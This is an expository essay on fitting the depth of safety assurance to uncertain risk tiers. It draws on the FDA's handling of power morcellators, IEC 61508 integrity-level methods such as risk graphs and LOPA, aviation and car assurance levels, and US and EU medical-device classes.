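# Matching the depth of safety assurance to risks that are themselves uncertain

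## What assurance tiers are and how a classification can be wrong

Regulators, standards bodies and developers of hazardous technology usually sort systems into risk categories and ask for more evidence of safety in the higher ones. A pacemaker, for example, goes through a longer examination than a tongue depressor. Because the category determines which tests the maker must run, it has to be chosen using what people know before those tests. An error in classification therefore affects the choice of tests and the rest of the assessment.

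One example is the power morcellator, a surgical tool with a spinning blade that cuts tissue into pieces small enough to pull out through a keyhole incision. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) placed most morcellators in class II, the middle of its three classes, where a maker usually has to show only that a new device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, its predicate. According to *Cancer Risk Led FDA to Warn Against Certain Uses of Power Morcellators* (2017), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, FDA cleared 25 morcellators between 1991 and 2014. FDA compared the first with a tool for joint surgery and each of the other 24 with an earlier morcellator. It reviewed performance data, such as component wear and electrical safety, for 11. Surgeons used the tools on fibroids, which are benign growths of the uterus, but a few of these growths were actually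 a cancer that resembles a fibroid, and the blade could scatter it through the abdomen. FDA received the first reports of this in December 2013.

Whether class II was the wrong class is debatable. FDA responded with warnings and new labels, and in October 2016 it cleared another morcellator by the same route. Its current advice, *Laparoscopic Power Morcellators*, limits the tool to selected women and to use with a tissue containment system. But FDA had to choose the class before anyone had measured the most important risk, and class II did not require anyone to measure it.

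### The basic terms

Assurance is the evidence and argument that give justified confidence that a system is safe enough. The Common Criteria (2006), an international standard for evaluating the security of computer products, defines it similarly, as "grounds for confidence". Under the standard, evaluators can increase assurance by examining more of the product, examining its design in finer detail, or working in a more structured and formal way. Used loosely, "depth of assurance" usually means all three together.

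The stakes are the severity and likelihood of the harm a system could cause. A tier is a risk category that sets how much assurance a system needs. Integrity levels for industrial safety functions, classes for medical devices and capability levels for AI models are all tiers.

Proportionality is the principle that the depth of assurance should rise with the stakes. Nuclear regulators call it the graded approach. The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Use of a Graded Approach in the Application of the Management System* defines it as matching the strictness of controls, as far as practicable, to the likelihood and possible consequences of losing control. In practice, the grade affects how much planning, inspection and testing an item gets, who has to approve it, how detailed the records are, and how well trained the staff must be. Organisations typically find three or four levels enough.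 The agency adds that grading changes how stringently people apply a requirement but never removes it.

Underclassification means placing a system in a lower tier than its real stakes warrant, and overclassification means placing it in a higher one. Reclassification means moving a system to another tier after the first decision. The European Union has reclassified breast implants and hip, knee and shoulder replacements, moving them out of the class its general rules would have given them.

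### Where the tiers came from

Medical devices have the oldest of the three regimes. The American classes date from a 1976 law, and a device that was lawfully on sale before 28 May of that year can still serve as a predicate. Europe set its own classification rules in a 1993 directive, which it replaced with a regulation in 2017. For industrial safety functions, such as the automatic shutdown of a chemical process, the standard IEC 61508 appeared in parts from 1998 and set out four safety integrity levels (SILs). Aviation and the car industry have comparable schemes. For AI, the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), published days before the first AI Safety Summit, described a practice it called responsible capability scaling. A developer names in advance the levels of dangerous ability that would trigger action, commits to specific safeguards at each level,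 and prepares to pause if the safeguards are not ready. Some developers were already doing parts of this, and the government offered the rest as voluntary options.

In all of these, the classification comes before most of the evidence. In the usual sequence for safety-critical software, as Graydon describes it in *Uncertainty and Confidence in Safety Logic*, developers assess the risks, write safety requirements to reduce them, assign a level to each requirement or component, and only then build and check the software with the rigour required for that level.

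### Why not examine everything at the highest level

The European Commission's *Classification of medical devices* (2010), since superseded, gives the standard reason for using tiers, which is that putting every device through the most rigorous procedure would be neither economically feasible nor justifiable in practice. In computer security, the Common Criteria has seven evaluation levels. Undated lecture slides from the University of Texas at Austin, *Common Criteria Evaluations*, put a level 2 evaluation at $100,000 to $170,000 and four to six months, and a level 4 evaluation at $300,000 to $750,000 and one to two years. According to the slides, the United States has ten independent laboratories, none of which tests above level 4, and the National Security Agency is the only American evaluator for higher levels. Because evaluators are scarce, reviewing harmless products leaves them less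 time for dangerous ones.

Developers also want to know early what they will have to prove. The Commission wanted manufacturers to be able to work out their product's class as soon as possible in development, so it favoured published rules that they could apply themselves, based on features such as how long a device stays in contact with the body and how far it penetrates. But rules applied at the design stage can use only what is known by then, and the Commission conceded that they would assign the wrong level of scrutiny to a small number of unusual devices.

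### How safe, and how sure

Discussions of tiers often conflate how safe a system must be with how confident people must be that it is that safe.

The difference is easiest to see with a safety function that acts only when something goes wrong, such as an emergency valve. Its probability of failure on demand (PFD) is the chance that it fails when needed. A valve with a PFD of *p* works on all of *n* independent demands with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Suppose engineers claim that the PFD is below 1 in 1,000, and the valve gets through 693 test demands without a failure. A valve exactly at the limit would do that about half the time, so the tests give only about 50% confidence in the claim. After 4,602 demands without failure, the confidence is 99%. The claim is the same in both cases, but the evidence for it is stronger in the second. If the engineers claimed only a PFD below 1 in 100, 459 demands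 without failure would be enough for 99% confidence.

Safety integrity levels (SILs) blur the distinction between how likely a function is to fail and how confident people are in that judgement. Formally, a SIL is a band of failure probabilities. For a function that acts on demand, SIL 2 means a probability of failure on demand between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100. But Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007) observe in *Confidence* that people also use SILs to indicate how sure they are of the judgement, and seem to expect higher levels to come with higher confidence. Graydon likewise finds that one label can stand for the confidence a system needs, the confidence its components need, or the confidence the evidence has provided. Someone who hears that a function "is SIL 2" may not know which meaning the speaker intends.

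A well-known principle in British safety practice is that the failure rate should be as low as reasonably practicable. A study group on computers in the UK nuclear industry, which included two of the three researchers, proposed a companion principle that people should be as confident as reasonably practicable that the claim is true. In 2007 Bloomfield and colleagues reported that nobody had yet adopted it.

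Neglecting confidence can make a large numerical difference. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, take assessors who are 99% sure that a new system's chance of catastrophic failure is at most one in a billion per use. If the assessors are wrong, the chance could be as high as 1 in 1,000. The upper bound on the risk at the next use is then

0.99 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.01 × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁵,

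or about 1 in 100,000, which is ten thousand times the figure in the claim. Nearly all of it comes from the 1% of doubt, and tightening the claim to one in a trillion would leave it practically unchanged. The inputs are illustrative, and nobody knows how often careful safety claims turn out false. But the researchers can point to the Boeing 737 MAX and Fukushima as proof that they sometimes do, and badly.

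### Five ways to get the tier wrong

A classification is a claim about a system, usually based on less evidence than later safety claims. It can be wrong in at least five ways.

1. Nobody listed the hazard. An AI developer with thresholds for biological weapons and cyberattacks has no threshold for a danger it did not think of.
2. The assessors misjudged the severity. Engineers rate the overflow of a fuel tank as a spill to clean up, when the vapour could ignite and destroy the site.
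3. They misjudged the likelihood. Published estimates of the chance that a presumed fibroid was a hidden sarcoma (the cancer in the morcellator case) ran from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000, and in 2014 FDA put it at about 1 in 350.
4. They drew the boundary of the system too narrowly. The morcellator data that FDA reviewed concerned the machine, but the harm came from the machine together with an undiagnosed tumour.
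5. The system or its use changed after the classification. A developer assesses an AI model by itself and later connects it to tools that let it act on other computers.

One case can involve several of these errors. FDA had known since 1991 that the morcellator's blade could spread tissue, so this was not an unlisted hazard, though it may look like one. The labels of 12 of the 25 devices recommended a bag for tissue that was cancerous or suspected to be, but that precaution did not help a woman whose cancer nobody suspected. The main weakness in the classification was the estimated likelihood of such a cancer, which is still disputed. One professional society thought 1 in 1,500 to 1 in 2,000 a better estimate than FDA's. Even so, a 2012 study of 1,091 operations at a single hospital had already found a rate nine times the 1 in 10,000 that doctors were quoting to patients.

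A device's use can change so gradually that no single step seems to create a new device. In 2000, FDA cleared a morcellator whose listed uses included removing the whole uterus, although its predicate was listed only for removing fibroids. FDA judged that the intended use was the same. Each such comparison may be reasonable, even though the chain of comparisons leads from the knee joint to the uterus. For AI models, the UK government suggested a fresh risk assessment after fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose) or other substantial changes, such as access to new tools. It also advised developers to consider what a model could do in combination with other models. It further advised them to take account of unexpected findings from exploratory work, because it doubted that tests fixed in advance would reliably catch every risk.

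### Why underclassification is harder to notice

Those harmed by overclassification usually know about it and have reason to complain. On the figures from the Texas slides, a company that has to take a product through level 4 when level 2 would have been enough loses at least $130,000 and six months. Users and their doctors complain too. After FDA's warning, two medical societies told GAO that women would lose a useful option and that more of them might have open abdominal surgery, which has a slower recovery and higher mortality. FDA officials answered with a 2016 study that had found fewer morcellator operations and no rise in complications from open surgery. The argument took place in public and with data. Somebody usually has a motive to point out the harms of excessive caution, though some go unnoticed, such as when a firm never develops a product because approval would be too expensive.

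Underclassification tends to go unnoticed because assessors examine products in lower tiers less closely. They require fewer of the tests that might reveal the error before a product goes on sale, and they receive information about it less often afterwards. Under the European rules described in MDCG's *Guidance on classification of medical devices* (2021), only implants and class III devices must undergo a clinical investigation before sale, and some of these are exempt. Makers of class IIb and III devices must update their safety reports at least once a year and makers of class IIa devices every two years, while class I manufacturers keep a report that the authorities see only if they ask for it.

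The concealment is only partial, because makers in every European class must report serious incidents, and American hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries to which a device may have contributed. But someone must first connect the injury with the device and then file the report. When FDA inspected five hospitals where morcellators had reportedly spread cancer, it found significant failures to meet the reporting rules. According to the trade publication MassDevice, the agency believed that these hospitals were not unusual and that some others reported little or nothing. An absence of reports therefore doesn't show that a device is safe, since a dangerous device that nobody is monitoring could also produce none.

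Most of the evidence on morcellators was available before the first report of harm. FDA based its estimate of hidden cancers, 1 in 350, on nine studies from a search of literature published from 1980 to 2011. The equivalence procedure tested whether one morcellator resembled another, which did not require a count of hidden cancers.

A higher class might not have prevented the harm. If the estimate of 1 in 350 is right, a clinical trial would have needed about 1,050 women to have a 95% chance of including even one with a hidden sarcoma. The investigators would then have had to follow her long enough to see the cancer spread, and to suspect the blade as the cause.

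## How safety engineers choose an integrity level

Engineers who design safety functions for industrial plants start from the hazard, whereas FDA cleared morcellators by comparing each one with an older tool. The engineers estimate how often a dangerous event would happen without the safety function, decide how often they could tolerate it, and use the ratio to work out how reliable the function must be. That reliability determines the function's safety integrity level (SIL). The procedure comes from IEC 61508, the International Electrotechnical Commission's standard for safety functions that depend on electrical, electronic or programmable equipment.

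### From hazard to SIL

The engineers first set the boundary of the equipment they are assessing. Lundteigen (2026), in *Functional Safety*, warns against drawing it too tightly, since studying a ship's propeller without its engine would miss the hazards that arise between the two. The engineers then look for hazards, often in a workshop called a hazard and operability study (HAZOP). The participants go through the plant drawings section by section and combine a property such as pressure or flow with a guideword such as "more", "less" or "reverse". For "more pressure" in a tank, they ask what could cause it, what would follow and what protection the plant already has.

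Next, engineers need to set a tolerable risk. British practice distinguishes unacceptable risks, acceptable risks, and a region in between where a company must keep reducing the risk until the cost of doing more would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit, but a calculation needs a single number. The offshore oil and gas industry often uses a limit of once in 10,000 years for the loss of a main safety function, such as the control room or the escape routes, and typically once in 100,000 years for any one event that could cause such a loss.

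In one of Lundteigen's examples, the pressure in a tank would exceed the design limit once in five years, and the company will tolerate this once in 10,000 years. The company must therefore reduce the risk by a factor of 10,000 / 5 = 2,000. A single safety function could do this if its PFD were at most 1 / 2,000, or 0.0005. The engineers could instead combine a function with a PFD of 0.01 and a separate device that fails at most one time in 20, because 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005. Multiplying the two figures is valid only if the protections fail independently.

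The probability of failure on demand (PFD) then determines the safety integrity level (SIL). For functions that are needed more than once a year, or that run continuously, engineers use the rate of dangerous failures per hour instead.

| SIL | PFD (function acts less than once a year) | Dangerous failures per hour (function acts more often or continuously) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
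| 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

If one function protects the tank alone, it needs SIL 3. If the second device also protects the tank, Lundteigen gives the function SIL 2, choosing the stricter level because 0.01 lies on the boundary between SIL 1 and SIL 2. A SIL therefore applies to one function in one arrangement of protections, and the same hazard can lead to different SILs in two plants. The standard does not allow a single system to be credited with a PFD below 0.00001, so a team that needs a lower figure has to redesign the process or add more protection. Some industries rule out even SIL 4 as unrealistic, though many railway signalling functions meet it.

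### What each SIL requires

The PFD calculation mainly covers random hardware failures. It largely misses design mistakes and software bugs, and engineers cannot work out how to build a system from a probability alone. IEC 61508 therefore attaches further requirements to each SIL, and the expense of a higher level comes from meeting them.

Some of the requirements concern architecture. Under the usual route in the 2010 edition, a complex component such as a programmable controller qualifies for SIL 1 at most on its own if between 60% and 90% of its failures are either harmless or caught by its own diagnostics. Two such components qualify for SIL 2, and three for SIL 3, provided any one of them can do the job alone. The designers must add the extra hardware even if their calculated PFD is already low enough.

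Others concern technique, and the standard has long tables of methods graded by SIL. For specifying what safety software must do, it makes no recommendation about formal methods (mathematical notations that allow proofs) at SIL 1, recommends them at SILs 2 and 3, and highly recommends them at SIL 4. According to Omron, a maker of industrial controls, developers using the hardware tables may leave out a highly recommended technique but must document the reason.

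Assessors must also be more independent at higher levels. At SIL 1 an independent person is enough, while SIL 4 requires a separate organisation. SILs 2 and 3 fall in between, and the stricter option applies if the design is new or complex or the team has little experience of similar ones. For the early phases, in which engineers choose the SIL, the 2010 edition instead bases the required independence on how many people an accident could kill or injure. This is sensible because engineers who choose too low a SIL don't also weaken the check on that choice.

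### The risk graph

IEC 61508 does not tell engineers how to determine the SIL. It offers several methods as examples, and a company can use another. One of the examples is the risk graph, a decision tree that came from a German standard and that engineers first used for machinery. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Extension to Chapter 2. SIL Allocation and Allocation Methods*, describe its four inputs with values for the process industry:

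- Consequence, in four categories, from a minor injury to more than one expected death.
- Exposure, in two categories, depending on whether people are in the danger zone for more or less than 10% of the time.
- Avoidability, in two categories. The better one applies if people would get a warning and have time to escape.
- Demand rate, in three categories, each ten times the one below. In the example the highest is one to ten dangerous events a year.

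The engineers use the first three answers to find a row of the graph and the demand rate to find a column, then read the SIL where the two meet. In the standard's example graph, the bottom row is for accidents with several deaths, frequent exposure and little chance of escape. Its entries are SIL 3 for the lowest demand rate, SIL 4 for the middle one and "b" for the highest. A "b" means that a single safety function is not enough.

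The method is quick because nobody has to state a probability, but the graph has probabilities built into it. A company that wants the graph to match its own limits has to calibrate it. For each cell, the engineers calculate

required PFD = tolerable frequency / (exposure × chance of not escaping × demand rate).

In one example, a company tolerates accidents in the worst category once in a million years. With constant exposure, no chance of escape and a demand every ten years, the required PFD is 10⁻⁶ / (1 × 1 × 0.1) = 10⁻⁵. The company treats this as beyond SIL 4, so it marks the cell "b" instead of the uncalibrated graph's SIL 4. An engineer who copied the graph from the standard would underclassify the function by the company's criteria. Even after engineers calibrate the graph by putting numbers on the categories, some lower rows can represent less risk than rows above them. Risk matrices,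 which plot severity against likelihood in a grid, have related flaws.

### Layer of protection analysis

Layer of protection analysis (LOPA) uses explicit numbers. American chemical companies and their industry's safety centre developed it in the 1990s, and British fuel depots adopted it after the explosion at the Buncefield depot in 2005. The analysts start with the frequency of an initiating event, such as a failed valve. They multiply it by the probability that each existing layer of protection fails, and by the probability of other conditions for harm, such as someone being nearby. They compare the result with the tolerable frequency, and the new safety function must close any remaining gap.

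Suppose that a dangerous event starts 0.1 times a year. An alarm tells an operator to intervene, and this fails one time in ten. Someone is present half the time. The frequency of harm without a further safety function is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.005 a year.

If the company will tolerate a frequency of 0.00001 a year, the new function needs a PFD of 0.00001 / 0.005 = 0.002, which is SIL 2. Suppose the analysts cannot rely on the operator and remove the credit for the alarm. The frequency rises to 0.05 a year, the required PFD falls to 0.0002, and the function needs SIL 3. Although the plant hasn't changed, the designers now need more redundancy and stricter development methods, and the assessors may have to come from outside the company. This step is large in practice, since process plants rarely need SIL 3, according to Chemical Processing's *Do You Really Need SIL 3?* (2010).

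Each SIL covers a factor of ten, so a credit of 0.1 always changes the required SIL by exactly one level. Errors smaller than a factor of ten can also change the level, depending on where the result lies in its band. Here the required PFD of 0.002 is only twice the boundary with SIL 3 but five times below the boundary with SIL 1. SIL 2 would therefore be too low if the initiating event happened three times as often as the analysts thought, but it would still be right if the event happened a third as often.

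Engineers should credit an alarm only if it is independent of whatever went wrong. In its guidance on human reliability, Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE, 2016) listed cases in which it would refuse the credit: the operator relies on the same sensor as the control system, has to close the same valve that another layer uses, or has other work to do at the time. Lundteigen and Rausand add that analysts should avoid crediting many layers that involve operators, who could be overloaded in an emergency.

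Chambers, Wilday and Turner (2009), in *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill*, examined 15 studies that fuel storage sites had sent to HSE. For the operator's response to an alarm, the studies usually used a failure probability of 0.1 from a standard without justifying it. Many did not show that their protection layers were independent, and often two layers appeared to share a level gauge or a controller. Some counted low staffing twice, once as a reason why nobody would be near the explosion and again as a reason why nobody would die. Only one study tested how much its conclusion depended on its inputs, and it varied only one input. The reviewers worked only from the documents, so some of the missing justification may have existed elsewhere.

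Most of these weaknesses made the risk look smaller, yet the recommended levels were often cautious. Twelve of the 15 studies ended with a target SIL. Dividing each study's risk target by its own estimate of the accident frequency shows that nine of these SILs were higher than the calculation required and one was lower. The reviewers thought this caution was sensible, given the quality of the data. It suggests that the analysts or their clients did not rely on the calculation alone.

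Analysts can also underestimate the required SIL by considering one cause at a time. *Comparison of a single initiating event verses a multiple initiating event approach* (Chambers, 2020) works through an imaginary petrol tank that can overflow for five reasons. The level gauge may stick, the crew may open the valves to the wrong tank, someone may miscalculate the free space, the ship may deliver too much, or a valve may fail to close. Taken separately, four of these causes call for a SIL 1 function and one needs no SIL. Together, the five would cause an explosion about 2.2 × 10⁻⁵ times a year, against a target of 10⁻⁷. The required PFD is then about 0.0046, which calls for SIL 2 rather than SIL 1.

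The same example includes a less obvious assumption about the weather. A large cloud of petrol vapour forms only in still air, so Chambers multiplies the frequency of every cause by 0.03, the chance of calm weather. Without that factor, the required PFD would be about 0.00014, which is SIL 3. The 0.03 comes from weather records and may well be right, but it reduces the calculated risk by more than an alarm does, and an analyst who misunderstood how the vapour spreads could get it badly wrong.

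Accepted practice also changes. Fearnley, a process safety consultant, points out that many companies completed their SIL assessments early, using risk matrices or crediting protection layers that assessors would no longer accept. A plant can run for decades with a level chosen this way.

### Aircraft and cars

Aircraft engineers choose a development assurance level mainly by how severely the aircraft, its crew and its passengers would be affected if a function failed or misbehaved. Level A is for catastrophic failures, which would normally destroy the aircraft and kill many of the people on board. Level B is for hazardous failures, level C for major ones, level D for minor ones and level E for those with no effect on safety. DO-178C, the aviation software standard, requires developers to meet 71 objectives at level A and 26 at level D. Engineers can assign a lower level to some components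 if an independent component would prevent the accident.

Engineers choose the assurance level based on the severity of a failure, not its likelihood. Under a separate requirement, a catastrophic failure must be extremely improbable, which regulators interpret as less than about once in a billion flight hours, and engineers use failure data to show that the hardware meets this target. The assurance level deals with mistakes in design and software, for which they have no comparable data.

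Car makers use automotive safety integrity levels (ASILs), which run from A to D, where D is the strictest. Under ISO 26262, engineers rate each hazardous event for severity, exposure and controllability. Exposure means how often the car is in a situation where the fault would be dangerous, such as driving at motorway speed. Controllability means how likely the driver or others are to avoid the harm. An event with the worst rating on all three gets ASIL D, and each step down on any of them lowers the ASIL by one level. Below ASIL A, ordinary quality management is enough.

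Here too, a small difference in judgement can change the level. The standard's guidance sets the boundary between the two worst controllability ratings at about 90% of drivers. When the other two ratings are at their worst, a sudden loss of power steering in a bend gets ASIL D if engineers think 88% of drivers could cope with it, and ASIL C if they think 92% could. The ratings don't include how often the fault itself occurs. ISO 26262 addresses that afterwards by limiting random hardware failures, with stricter limits for higher ASILs.

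A scheme's omissions matter most when nobody knows how likely a hazard is. Analysts have to supply a demand rate for a SIL calculation, and they can easily mistake a lack of experience for a low frequency. Lundteigen gives a five-point scale for HAZOP workshops whose middle category is for events that people can imagine but have not yet experienced. When a new technology enters service, every accident it could cause falls into that category or a lower one. Analysts can guard against this by entering a high demand rate and a failure probability of 1 for any layer they cannot justify, but each tenfold increase in either figure raises the required SIL by one, and a higher SIL costs more.

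The Norwegian offshore industry avoids some of this guesswork by publishing minimum SILs, calculated from field data, for common safety functions. This works well for functions that hundreds of platforms already use, but engineers still have to use the risk graph or LOPA for anything unusual.

In aviation, an unknown likelihood cannot lower the integrity level, which is an advantage with a new design. But a function needed once in the life of a fleet may get the same treatment as one needed on every flight. The scheme also relies heavily on the severity rating, which can depend on a doubtful assumption about how pilots will react, as it did with the Boeing 737 MAX. The car industry's scheme has a similar weakness. Engineers can learn from traffic data how often people drive on motorways, even for a new kind of car, but they have no data on how drivers will handle the failure of a feature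 they have never used.

### Whether a SIL predicts software failures

The SIL calculation produces a failure probability, and IEC 61508 applies the resulting level to software as well as hardware. However, Khlaaf (2023) explains in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* that hardware safety methods rely on measured rates of random failure, while software failures are systematic. For example, if two parts of a program can wrongly change the same data at once, the fault is there from the start, and only a design change will remove it.

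IEC 61508 calls for more rigorous development at higher SILs. Ladkin (2010), in *Software-Richtlinien für IEC 61508*, objects that nobody has shown a connection between the recommended methods and the failure rates that the SILs represent. Ladkin accepts that some companies can document that their software is very good. One British firm had achieved error rates up to a hundred times lower than the one to three errors per thousand lines that some experts considered typical of safety-critical code. But that record reflects the firm's methods and also its culture and stable staff, which IEC 61508 cannot require.

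Testing alone is not a practical way to show that software meets the higher safety integrity levels (SILs). Under the usual statistical model, showing with 95% confidence that software fails less than once in *N* hours takes about 3*N* hours of testing without a failure. The least demanding limit for SIL 1 in continuous operation is one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours. Ladkin calculates that testing to that limit would take about 34 years, and that a limit ten times stricter would take 342. Developers can shorten this by running many copies at once, but the higher SILs still require an enormous number of test hours. Ladkin would have replaced much of the guidance with a chain of rigorous demonstrations, from the written requirements down to the compiled program.

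IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), a draft of the standard's next edition, concedes that the probability of systematic failures "cannot in general be quantified". It still allows a developer who has met all the requirements to claim that the function achieves its target, and justifies this by practical experience and judgement. Lundteigen defends the levels more fully, arguing that a PFD covers only some kinds of failure and rests on uncertain data, so engineers need another way to decide how much care to take over the rest.

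This is a good defence of SILs as grades of effort, because it is reasonable to take more care over software that could kill more people, even if nobody can say how much safer the extra care makes it. It is weaker as a defence of the failure probabilities attached to them. LOPA multiplies the PFD of a safety function by other probabilities, so any error in the PFD carries into the result. The aviation rules are more cautious, since DO-178C does not allow engineers to use a software level as if it were a failure rate.

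The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date for the third edition of IEC 61508. The final vote on its general requirements and software parts closed on 13 November 2026 (IEC, 2026), and the 2010 edition was still current in early December. The new edition distinguishes more clearly between the SIL that a function needs and "systematic capability", a grade for how well a component's developers have guarded against design faults. It also has new rules on the independence of assessors and clearer requirements for formal methods. For AI, the IEC draft sorts software into three technology classes. The standard covers the first by itself and the second only together with a separate specification. For the third, engineers can apply a SIL to the hardware that runs the software, but the draft provides no way to assign one to the software itself.

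The part of the standard with example methods for choosing a SIL has changed much less. The only significant technical changes IEC lists are updated references and alignment with the other parts, so engineers will choose levels much as before.

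## How regulators put medical devices into classes

Device regulators usually classify a whole type of product at once, mainly by what the maker intends it for, whereas safety engineers work out an integrity level for one function in one plant. According to the FDA's *Classify Your Medical Device*, the agency has defined about 1,700 generic types of device and assigned each to one of three classes. A maker whose product fits one of these types can look up its class, but classification is harder when a product fits none of them or fits one only loosely.

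### The American classes

Class I is for products with little potential for harm. Their makers follow only the general controls, which apply to every device and require makers to register with FDA, meet rules on labelling and manufacturing quality, and report serious problems. For class II, FDA adds special controls for each type of device, such as performance tests, specific warnings or monitoring after sale. Class III covers devices that sustain life, some implants, and devices that could pose an unreasonable risk of injury, all of which need premarket approval.

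FDA's *Regulatory Controls* labels classes I, II and III "low to moderate", "moderate to high" and "high" risk, but by law a device's class also depends on how much is known about it. FDA can put a device in class II only if it has enough information to write special controls that, together with the general ones, give reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness. A device can therefore be in class III because it is dangerous, or because nobody yet knows how to control its risks. A SIL calculation has no similar rule for assigning poorly understood hazards to a stricter level.

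### Three routes to market

Premarket approval is the most demanding route. The maker has to show that the device itself is safe and effective for its intended use, normally with clinical trials. A competitor with a similar product has to produce its own evidence.

Most makers of class II devices use a 510(k) submission to show that the new device is substantially equivalent to a predicate. The two devices must have the same intended use. If their technology differs, the maker must also show that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate and that the difference raises no different questions of safety and effectiveness. Laboratory tests are often enough. FDA then "clears" the device, whereas it "approves" class III devices.

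The De Novo route is for new types of device with low or moderate risk. The maker recommends a class, supplies supporting data and, for class II, proposes special controls. If FDA agrees, it creates a new device type. If FDA declines, the maker can seek premarket approval or discuss reclassification, according to the flow chart in DiMe's *De Novo Request Review Process*.

### Why new types of device start in class III

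*Medical Devices; Radiology Devices; Classification of the Radiological Computer Aided Triage* (2020), published by FDA in the Federal Register, explains the rule for novel devices. Any device that was not on sale before 28 May 1976 is automatically in class III, "regardless of the level of risk posed by the new device". It stays there until FDA puts it in a lower class or finds it substantially equivalent to a predicate that does not need premarket approval. The rule applies even if FDA doesn't suspect a danger or know that the device exists, and someone else has to make the case for a lower class.

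For two decades, this rule meant that even the maker of a low-risk device had to seek premarket approval or petition FDA to reclassify the device if it had no predicate. According to FDA's *De Novo Classification Process* (2021), Congress created the De Novo process in 1997 to avoid the effort of premarket approval for devices that lesser controls could make safe. At first, a maker had to submit a 510(k) and have FDA reject it before requesting a De Novo classification. Since 2012, according to FDA's *Evaluation of Automatic Class III Designation (De Novo) Summaries*, makers have been able to apply directly.

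The presumption of class III applies only to the first device of a type. After a De Novo decision, that device can serve as a predicate, and makers of later devices need only show that theirs are equivalent to it and meet the same special controls. This saves a lot of repeated work, but if FDA underestimated a risk or left out a necessary test the first time, the mistake can carry over to every later device of the type.

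### How a broad reading of equivalence avoids the rule

A maker can avoid automatic class III by persuading FDA that a new design is equivalent to a device already on the market. The decision depends heavily on how generally FDA describes the intended use. "Cutting tissue during keyhole surgery", for example, covers both the first morcellator and its predicate, the tool for joint surgery. If FDA had insisted on a closer match in 1991, the morcellator would have started in class III. The De Novo route, which offers a middle option, did not yet exist, and its absence probably encouraged both makers and reviewers to interpret equivalence generously. Some metal hip implants and surgical meshes that later caused serious harm also reached the market through 510(k) clearance.

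FDA still reads equivalence broadly in some cases. In June 2020 it cleared Rapid ASPECTS, a program that helps doctors assess damaged brain tissue on CT scans and is named after a score for judging the early effects of a stroke. FDA lists the program under the regulation for diagnostic software for "Lesions Suspicious For Cancer". According to Innolitics, a company that republishes FDA's device records, the review took 94 days, and in March 2024 FDA cleared a second program that calculates the score, CINA-ASPECTS, under the same regulation.

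There is a reasonable case for this. Cancer software and stroke software can both measure features in part of an image and help a doctor interpret them. The cancer regulation requires makers to show that doctors read scans better with the software than without it, which is a useful test for stroke software too. But a doctor who gets a wrong answer about a possible tumour can often order a biopsy or another scan, whereas a wrong answer about a stroke may affect treatment within the hour. A De Novo review would probably still have put stroke software in class II, but FDA would have had to write a list of risks for it from the beginning.

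### The European rules

The European Union has four classes: I, IIa, IIb and III. The manufacturer classifies a device by its intended purpose, using 22 rules in an annex to the Medical Device Regulation. If more than one rule applies, the manufacturer must use the strictest. Manufacturers of most class I devices declare for themselves that their devices meet the requirements. For class IIa and above, this must be checked by a notified body, an organisation designated by a national authority.

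Europe has no equivalent of automatic class III. Under the general rules, a non-invasive device or a powered device is in class I unless a more specific rule applies. A device the drafters did not foresee could therefore start in the highest class in the United States and the lowest in Europe. In Europe, an independent expert panel does later consider how new a device is when deciding whether to give an opinion on the clinical evidence, but it sees only some of the devices that the rules have already placed in a high class, such as class III implants.

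Software has its own rule, Rule 11. Software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is in class IIa. The class rises to IIb if those decisions could cause a serious deterioration in someone's health or a surgical intervention, and to III if they could cause death or irreversible deterioration. Software that monitors bodily processes is in class IIa, or in class IIb if it monitors vital signs whose changes could put the patient in immediate danger. All other software is in class I. Under the earlier directive, manufacturers could put much diagnostic software in class I and certify it themselves, so Rule 11 made many products subject to review by a notified body for the first time.

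The International Medical Device Regulators Forum, a group of national regulators, published a risk grid for software in 2014. The grid combines the seriousness of the patient's condition with the importance of the software's output to the medical decision. Software can diagnose or treat, "drive" care by helping with a diagnosis or sorting urgent cases, or only inform a doctor about the options. The forum's categories run from I to IV, with IV the highest. European guidance on software matches these categories to classes under Rule 11 as follows.

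| Patient's condition | Software treats or diagnoses | Software drives care | Software informs care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | IV (EU class III) | III (EU class IIb) | II (EU class IIa) |
| Serious | III (EU class IIb) | II (EU class IIa) | I (EU class IIa) |
| Not serious | II (EU class IIa) | I (EU class IIa) | I (EU class IIa) |

The grid and the text of Rule 11 sometimes give different classes. Under the text, the class depends on how much harm the medical decision could do. The grid also counts the doctor's part in that decision as a safeguard, much as an engineer gives credit for a protection layer in LOPA. If the doctor relies on the software more than the maker expected, the credit is too large.

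### Stroke software under both systems

In 2018 FDA used the De Novo route to classify ContaCT, a program made by Viz.ai. ContaCT analyses CT scans taken with contrast dye to look for a blockage of a large artery in the brain, a type of stroke that needs very urgent treatment. If it finds a suspected blockage, it alerts a specialist. The radiologist still reads every scan in the usual way. FDA's decision summary, which Innolitics has republished, calls the program a "notification-only" tool.

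Viz.ai tested the software on 300 stored scans from two American sites. About half of the scans showed a blockage. The software detected 87.8% of the blockages and gave no alert on 89.6% of the other scans. For 44 of the blockages it detected, the hospital had recorded when the radiologist told the specialist. The software took 7 minutes on average and the radiologist took 59, and the software was faster in 42 of the 44 cases.

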